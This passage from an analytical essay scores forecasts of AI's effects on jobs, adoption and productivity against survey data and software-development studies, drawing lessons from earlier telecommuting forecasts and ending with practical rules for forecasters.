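Among the older forecasts, the survey of employers' plans scored best, and similar surveys now cover AI. The table puts them beside Amodei's predictions.

| Forecast | Made | Due | No-change baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | – | About 90% at one keen company by April 2026 |
| 32% of organizations using AI cut staff because of it (McKinsey's respondents) | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 | 0% | 14% |
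| 39% do so (McKinsey's respondents) | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | 14% | Open |
| 28.2% of businesses use AI (Census Bureau survey) | Late 2026 | About May 2027 | 25.0% | Open |
| Unemployment of 10–20% (Amodei) | May 2025 | May 2030 | 4.2% | Open |

Organizations using AI cut jobs because of it less often than survey respondents had forecast. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 14 per cent of respondents at such organizations said AI had helped reduce their workforce over the past year. A year earlier, 32 per cent had expected that. The forecast was off by 18 points, 1.3 times the 14-point error of a forecast that nobody would cut jobs because of AI. Respondents also overestimated job growth, since 13 per cent expected AI to add staff and 8 per cent said it had. The 552 people who answered in both years showed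 the same pattern, so a change in who replied cannot explain it.

Firms have predicted their own use of AI much better. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI within six months, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. By late 2026, 25.0 per cent of establishments used AI, which *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts at 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months before. AI use is probably easier to predict than job cuts because a firm can start using AI by buying a subscription, but to cut jobs it also needs the AI to do the work well enough and somebody to reorganize what remains.

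The new forecast is for AI use to rise by about 3 points, to 28.2 per cent of establishments. Every business in the survey reports whether it will be using AI in the next six months, so the 28.2 per cent should include those already using it. Lichtenberg instead describes the forecast as "another" 28.2 per cent, which would mean that use is about to double.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of code changes labelled as written by AI reached about 90 per cent in April 2026, seven months after his latest date. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports the same level at Anthropic itself, from a securities filing. Amodei was therefore right about the direction of change and, at companies this keen on AI, about its size, though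 his forecast was somewhat early. A miss of months is very good by the standards of the telecommuting forecasts. But readers who took the prediction to mean that companies would soon need few programmers would have been wrong about the company in the study. Total code changes there grew 3.1-fold while changes per active developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely written code before.

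Goldman's forecast is much further from coming true. One in 11 of roughly 160 million American workers is about 14.5 million people. The bank's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, but even with its broader model, the bank estimated a net loss of only about 11,000 jobs a month in June 2026. At that pace, losing 14.5 million jobs would take about 110 years. Briggs's forecast depends on a sudden change rather than a steady pace, as a correct forecast of today's home working would have in 2019. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects the current job market, with little hiring and little firing, to last one more year.

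### How many organizations use AI

At the end of 2025, estimates of AI use at work ranged from 18 to 78 per cent, for the same kinds of reasons that surveys of home working differed.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% |

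Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because large firms use AI most and employ the most people, while most firms are small. The second row, from the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), suggests that firm size explains less than he thinks. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure by 14 points, less than a quarter of the gap between it and 78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the questions define use and who answers them. Allen also notes that senior executives may now feel pressure to report that their companies use AI.

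A change in the survey question has also distorted the trend. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. Since then it has asked about use in any business function, and Grundy and Breaux (2026) explain in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* that a supplement now covers 15 of these functions, from finance to marketing. Reported use rose from just under 10 per cent in September 2025, under the old question, to 18 per cent three months later, under the new one, but most of that increase came from the change of question.

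Between August 2025 and August 2026, the share of American employees who used AI at work every day rose from 10 to 16 per cent. The share who used it at least a few times a week rose from 23 to 32 per cent, and the share who used it at least a few times a year rose from 45 to 53 per cent. The earlier figures are from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and the later ones from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use grew by more than half, proportionally faster than occasional use. The number of days that telecommuters spent at home did not rise like this in the 1990s.

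### What organizations have got from it

The gains so far are larger for individuals than for their employers. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it, about the same share as in 2025. Gallup found that 65 per cent of employees in organizations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) finds that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate.

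These are people's opinions of their own work. Software offers better evidence because computers record each stage of it.

He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits, so conditions there were unusually favourable to them. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level in April 2026, two months before the deadline. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a gain of 46 per cent to AI. Two stricter methods give smaller gains that could be due to chance, though these methods probably understate an effect that builds up with use.

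Each developer's output rose when that developer began using AI, not when management ordered its use. The gain was about 12 per cent at first and grew as the developer used AI more. Pull requests also got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work to meet the target. But the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, though that measure would not reveal problems that take years to appear.

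Demirer and colleagues examined whether developers who used AI released more software as well as writing more code, and whether people used the new software. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with similar people in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted the full range of AI tools made 180 per cent more commits, or saved changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the versions that users can install. In four large app stores, the number of new apps mostly rose, but total use of them did not. Much of the extra software may be poor, or people may not have found it yet. The study leaves out programs that companies write for their own staff, where the gains could be larger.

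To explain this, Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage of the work. They find an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that each is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose the amount of AI work and the amount of human work that has to follow it both start at 1. If the AI work doubles and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If the AI work grows tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and further increases add almost nothing. If both double, output doubles. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a company can produce many times more code and only slightly more software.

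### Why the old lesson may carry over

Exposure scores can mislead in the same way as the early counts of telecommuting jobs. In the Census working paper, AI had reduced employment in only 2 per cent of firms, and two-thirds of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks. Firms that applied AI to more functions and invested in new ways of working were more likely to have cut jobs. Once both factors were accounted for, workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. An exposure score covers tasks, so it leaves out how widely a firm applies AI and whether it invests in new ways of working, which appear to matter most for staffing.

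In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They now also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

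McKinsey's survey fits their view. Nearly three-quarters of the organizations that got the most from AI had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the rest. But only 92 organizations were in the first group, and a company already doing well may find it easier to reorganize. Managers matter again. Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. In San Diego in the 1990s, a manager's refusal was the most common barrier to telecommuting.

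AI has also created work, as earlier office technology did. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022, beyond the normal trend for construction. That is more than the layoffs companies blamed on AI, though the two counts are not strictly comparable and the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished.

Almost any delay would seem to confirm Kapoor and colleagues' argument, as was true of Berezin's argument in 1975. Their argument can be scored only if it includes a number and a date, such as the share of firms that will have replaced a whole department with AI by 2030.

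### Why AI may be different

Telecommuting moved work elsewhere, but the employer still paid somebody to do it. AI does some of the work itself, so the employer may save part of a wage. At the company in He and colleagues' study, spending on the main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer a month, which is small compared with a developer's salary. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said they had restricted their use of AI because of costs, but a company that does so gives up much more than a manager in 1974 who declined to buy a clerk a terminal.

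Workers can also start using AI without permission, whereas they could not telecommute for long without their employer noticing. In the Census working paper, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, but only 18 per cent of firms said they used it in a business function.

AI also improves far faster than office equipment did. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 per cent for one of the company's models in November 2026. A forecaster in 2025 who dismissed AI because it failed almost every project would have been out of date within 13 months. Growth at that rate has to slow because the share cannot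 pass 100 per cent, but two data points give little indication of when.

Better models do not automatically produce better results at work. In one study, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after any of three major releases, but Demirer and colleagues found that gains followed the timing of major launches. The second finding deserves more weight because the first study had only 36 developers without AI to compare with by the last release.

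The most important difference may be that AI can remove some obstacles to its own use. At He and colleagues' company, human reviewers became the bottleneck, so the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of changes that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. H in the formula above therefore no longer has to stay fixed. But reviewing became less thorough, since the share of changes on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. A company in a business where mistakes are dangerous might not accept that.

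New firms can also avoid old habits. At the same company, AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code begun since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. If old code makes AI less useful, old procedures may too, and a new firm has neither. Allen cites research showing that young firms are active users of AI. But Cairncross's worst forecast was that small firms would rival big ones, and so far large companies are adopting AI faster. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organizations using AI agents beyond the trial stage rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 per cent.

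Advocates of rapid change have a better case than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Kapoor and colleagues write that people who expect superintelligence to transform society often ignore organizational obstacles. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but it discusses slow experiments, missing data, laws and people's habits at length. He argues that these will hold AI back at first, and that AI will then increasingly find ways around them. For instance, it might design an experiment with fewer steps or draft the application that a regulator requires.

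Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a second argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), that companies are slow to adopt early AI tools because they must change their procedures and software to use them. In his account, an agent that could work as a remote colleague, reading messages, joining calls and using ordinary programs, would fit into the company as it is. If so, adoption figures for earlier tools are a poor guide to later adoption, because firms could put off most of it until such an agent arrived and then move quickly.

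The record of home working partly supports this argument. Since 2020 many firms have learned to send work to people they rarely see and to judge them by the results, and an AI agent could use the same channels. The record also gives a reason for doubt, because for decades companies had employees who could work remotely but did not trust them to do so. An agent would need access to confidential files, and somebody would have to answer for its mistakes.

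The evidence so far suggests that delays will be shorter for AI than they were for telecommuting. The software company doubled its output within a year of setting the target, while home working became common only after half a century and a pandemic. But the company was close to an ideal case, and its work was programming, where AI is most advanced.

### One office task, worked through

Mokhtarian's multiplicative model can turn an exposure score into a forecast, such as the share of suppliers' invoices that AI will check with no person looking at them. Every number below is invented.

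| Question | Now | If auditors accept AI checks |
|---|---|---|
| What share of invoices could AI check correctly? | 80% | 80% |
| What share are at firms that allow it? | 30% | 75% |
| What share of those are in files that the AI can reach? | 50% | 50% |
| What share of those do staff hand over to it? | 60% | 85% |
| What share of those does nobody check again? | 40% | 80% |
| Share of all invoices checked by AI alone | 2.9% | 20.4% |

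An exposure score would capture only the first row. If AI could check 95 per cent of invoices, the result in the "Now" column would rise from 2.9 to just 3.4 per cent.

Three of the other rows are low because nobody wants the blame for a payment that only a machine has checked. Managers therefore forbid AI checks, staff avoid them, and supervisors repeat the work. If auditors announced that they would accept AI checks, all three shares could rise together, as the shares for home working did in 2020. The result would then be seven times as high. A forecaster who calculated the effect of each rise separately and added the three gains would expect only about 11 per cent.

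The effect on staff is much smaller. Suppose the invoices AI can handle take half as long to check as the average, because people keep the difficult ones, and checking invoices takes a quarter of the department's hours. The time saved is then 20.4 per cent × ½ × ¼, or 2.6 per cent of the department's hours. Because checking would take less time, the firm might also start to check bills it used to pay without looking, which would use up some of the saving.

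The date depends on when the auditors change their minds. If the chance of that is 10 per cent each year, the chance that it happens within five years is 41 per cent. The average forecast for the fifth year is then about 10 per cent of invoices, but the actual share will probably be near 3 per cent or near 20 per cent. A smooth curve through 10 per cent would be wrong in either case, just as smooth curves were wrong about home working both before and after 2020.

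### Rules for forecasters

The scored cases suggest some practical rules for anyone forecasting AI's effects on an organization.

- Label technical potential as potential. An exposure score needs that label every time somebody quotes it, because a potential can be a bad forecast, as the National Academy of Engineering's fifth of workers was for 2000.
- Forecast how much people use AI as well as how many use it. The Department of Transportation did well on the number of telecommuters but badly on their days at home.
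- Measure results as close to the customer as possible. Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30, so a forecast based on commits would have exaggerated the gain sixfold.
- Trust firms' plans for things they can simply decide to do. Employers' plans for home working came close, and so did their plans to use AI, but their forecasts of AI job cuts were worse than a forecast of none.
- Look for one cause behind several obstacles, and work out what happens if it goes away. Mokhtarian's model treated its obstacles as separate, and three of them gave way together in 2020.
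- Estimate the new work as well as the work that disappears. Leaving it out made Giuliano's forecast about paper some 20 years too early.
- If the date is unclear, list what has to happen first, as Sellen and Harper did for paper. For AI, such a list might include auditors' rules, insurance for an agent's mistakes, and agents that can work with old systems.
- Give sceptical forecasts an expiry date. The claim that the paperless office was a myth had none. Anyone who cites the flat 37 per cent in McKinsey's survey as proof that AI does not pay should check it again next year.
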